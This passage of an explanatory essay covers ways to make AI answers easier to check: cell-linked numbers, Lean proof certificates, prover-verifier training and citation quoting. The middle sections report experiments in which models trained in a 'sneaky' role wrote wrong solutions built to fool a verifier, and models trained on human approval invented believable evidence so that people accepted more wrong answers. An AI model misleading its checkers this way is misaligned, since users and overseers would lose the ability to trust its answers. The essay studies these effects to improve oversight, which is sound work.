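Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, applied the same principle to numbers. The model receives a table in which every cell has a name. It writes a cell's name where a number should go, and software fills in the value. The reader sees ordinary text, but hovering over a number shows which cell it came from. The model can also write a small formula, such as the sum of two cells, so the reader can see which figures went into a total.

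The model can't mistype a number this way, though it can choose the wrong cell. In summaries of 20 basketball games, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right cell. Adding the references afterwards, by searching the table for a matching number, identified the right cell less than half the time, presumably because the same number often appears in several cells.

The researchers then asked 60 people to look for errors in four summaries each, two with links and two without. They had created the errors by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most two. People took 20% less time with the links and were just as likely to find the errors.

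Links of this kind therefore make checks quicker without changing the share of errors they catch. If the 46-second check used earlier became 20% quicker, it would be worth doing once a wrong answer cost about $3.05 instead of $3.80, assuming a 9% error rate and no false alarms. In Lijo's model of how long to keep checking, finding mistakes 20% faster would cut the share that remain in finished work from 0.85% to 0.68%.

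The links don't cover the words around the numbers. In a budget summary, the claim that grocery spending "fell to $412" could link to the correct cell even though spending was lower the month before. The method also needs a table, so it suits bank statements and loan schedules much better than a question about whether to accept a settlement.

### A proof that a small program can check

Some answers can come with a certificate, meaning extra information that lets the user confirm the result with a simple procedure. If a chatbot claims that 8,633 isn't prime, it can add that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Finding those two factors by hand takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them.

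Mathematicians can get certificates for much harder results by writing them in Lean, a language for proofs. A small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how convincing it would sound in English.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a famous 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *黎曼猜想证明获认证* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives an estimate of more than 250,000 pages for the proof written out as ordinary mathematics. At two minutes a page, which is much too fast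 for mathematics, one person would need about four years of full-time work to read it.

Checking it took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
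- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

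Computers did nearly all of this work, but only people could judge whether the formal statement means the same as the hypothesis in ordinary mathematical language. To do that, they had to read only one statement and its definitions, instead of 17 million lines. A lay user can't do even that, so they have to trust the experts who did. But many experts can read a short public statement, and any of them can point out a mistake.

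A valid proof can be useless if it proves the wrong statement. The sports club's web page in the earlier example showed a member's address to anyone who typed in their membership number. Suppose the volunteer had specified that "entering a membership number displays that member's details". A computer could prove that the page does this for every possible number, and the page would still give addresses to strangers, because nobody specified who may see them. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post on an AI proof, points out that formal verification shows that people built what they wrote down, but doesn't show whether it was the right thing to write down.

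A program is easier to check when it comes with tests. For example, a chatbot that writes code to rename holiday photos can add a list of tests, such as "two photos taken in the same second get different names". The computer runs the tests in moments, and the user only has to read the list and look for missing cases. However, a chatbot that misunderstood the request may repeat the mistake in its tests, so the user should add at least one case of their own.

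### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Most explanations in everyday language have no certificate, so researchers have tried training models to write reasoning that is easier to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first describes what happened without such training, when a team at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school math problems. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with the original model's solutions.

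The team then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which had been trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. In each round, the verifier first learned to predict which of the prover's solutions were correct. The prover then trained in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did. The verifier trained on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same trick was less likely to convince it again.

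Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong one, including those written to fool it. In the terms used for users' checks, it has no false alarms and a 100% catch rate, which real models approach but do not reach.

One of the problems shows how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution set up the calculation correctly but gave five times nine as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, so its arithmetic was correct (3 × 5 = 15) but Shawna's age was wrong.

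As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, until they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions. But the model's own accuracy rose only half as much as it did when the team rewarded only correct answers. The team calls this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the model solved 60% of problems after the legibility training and 80% when rewarded only for correct answers.

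The size of the verifier also mattered. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it can't be used for most advice.

Encouragingly, solutions written for a weak computer model also became easier for people to check. But most adults could solve these problems themselves given more than 45 seconds. The experiment therefore shows that clear writing helps people who are short of time, but not whether it would help people who don't know the subject.

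### Training a model to win approval

AI companies commonly train chatbots on human ratings instead, which can make their answers harder to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to earn approval and then measured how well people could spot their mistakes. On reading questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer against a long passage. On programming problems, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

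| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, imitation of careful judges | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, imitation of chatbot users' preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. People spent as much time as before on the reading questions and slightly more on the programs, so they had not become careless. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, which left fewer contradictions, one of the few clues lay users have. The trained models' programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed all three to five tests that a student had written.

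For the first row of the table, the catch rate fell from 59% before training to 35% after. A three-minute check costs $1 at $20 an hour. At a 9% error rate, the check would be worth its cost if a wrong answer cost at least about $19 before training, or about $32 after.

The two experiments are compatible because they used different rewards. Solutions became hard to follow when models were rewarded only for correct answers, and people had trouble catching wrong answers when models were rewarded only for approval. The prover-verifier game rewards a convincing solution only if it is also correct, and the checker keeps seeing new attempts at deception. Wen and colleagues likewise found that models misled people far less often after training that rewarded true correctness.

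Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human approval, so the percentages don't describe today's chatbots. But a company still has the problem if it trains on ratings from users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Splitting the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee avoid the legibility tax by using two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a weak verifier can check, and has to keep the solver's answer. Its training rewards a convincing rewrite only when the solver was right, so it shouldn't learn to make wrong solutions convincing.

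The solver got 57.0% of school math problems right by itself and 56.9% with the translator, while a single model trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. The 22.3% may be unfairly low, because the single model couldn't reason before writing its solution. The translated solutions looked shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theory behind these games usually assumes a checker who carries out each check correctly, but a person may misjudge even a check laid out for them, and an honest model may fail to answer a fair question. The paper also describes *Self-Proving Models* (Amit and others, 2025), in which a fixed program written by people questions the model about each answer it gives. The program has to reject wrong answers no matter who supplies them, so a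 weak model leaves the user with fewer approved answers rather than falsely approved ones, which is the safer way to fail. The method only works for questions where people can write such a program, and nobody yet knows how to do that for questions about back pain.

### What the format can't fix

An exact quotation can come from a bad source. Software would have matched every word quoted from the April Fools' story about bees powering computers. Guidelines also go out of date, so even a medical claim that its source fully supports can be wrong.

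Checking quotations against their source usually won't reveal an omission. A summary of a lease can quote the document perfectly and still leave out the renewal clause. A fixed form makes omissions easier to see, but only for items that somebody thought to include. If a tenants' association listed 15 items that every lease summary must cover, with a supporting sentence for each, a blank beside "renewal" would be easy to notice.

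Advice is even harder to check, because a recommendation to accept an $800 settlement can be bad when every quotation and sum behind it is right. The format still separates the facts from the judgment, so the tenant can ask a lawyer a narrower question.

### Who pays for the check

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot whether a tax extension also postpones payment, and each spends 46 seconds checking the answer. Together they spend about 12,800 hours, worth $256,000, and still miss about a quarter of the mistakes. The chatbot's provider could ask an accountant once, for perhaps $50, and ensure the answer stays right until the rules change.

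This works only for questions that many people share. Nobody else has the same lease, and a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Mechanical checks don't have this limit, because software can match quotations in every answer at very little cost. According to Anthropic's documentation, turning on citations slightly increases the input text that developers pay for, and the quoted text doesn't count as output.

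Certificates can be expensive to produce. Another commenter under the Navier-Stokes post estimates that the computing for one of OpenAI's Lean proofs cost $1 million or $2 million. But the producer pays that once, and rerunning the check costs far less. Publishing the certificate is also better than showing a "verified" badge, because a mistake in a provider's private check would reach every user, and none of them could repeat the check to find it.

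Providers still have reasons to prefer fluent answers. Crowdworkers in Worledge and colleagues' study rated freely written answers as more fluent and more useful than quotations, although fewer of the sentences in those answers were fully supported. They found the 2024 version of Google's Gemini useful, even though its citations fully supported only 15% of its sentences. One medical answer shows why people might like an answer less when it consists entirely of quotations. Asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoting system gave nine quotations, including a description of the finger-pricking device. A more freely written version gave the same information in four sentences.

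Users also can't easily reward a provider for being right, because someone who never learns whether an answer was correct will judge the chatbot on things they can see, such as speed and tone. The provider would pay the whole cost of an extra check, while most of the benefit would go to users who don't know they received it. This argument is weaker for business customers such as hospitals, which have more to lose and can test products before buying. In a survey of 200 people by the same researchers, users preferred search engines to chatbots without citations when the stakes were high, so some ordinary users may also want answers with visible sources.

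Existing rules don't necessarily shift the burden of checking to the provider. When a court issues a fine for citing an invented case, the person who filed the citation pays it. The EU's labeling law can help people identify AI-made pictures, but a label doesn't make a claim easier to check.

Mathematicians have begun to write their own norms. According to The Washington Post, more than 2,300 people have signed the Leiden Declaration, which sets out guidelines for using AI ethically and transparently in mathematics. The four grounds for accepting the Riemann proof work as an informal standard, under which whoever announces a result also supplies a file that anyone can check. Liu reports that the stricter rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, require formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians.

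A similar rule could require chatbots to show the exact supporting passage beside every deadline, fee and drug dose. Regulators or consumer groups could test compliance with little effort by running the text search themselves, though they would still need people to read a sample and look for the equivalent of "and pay".
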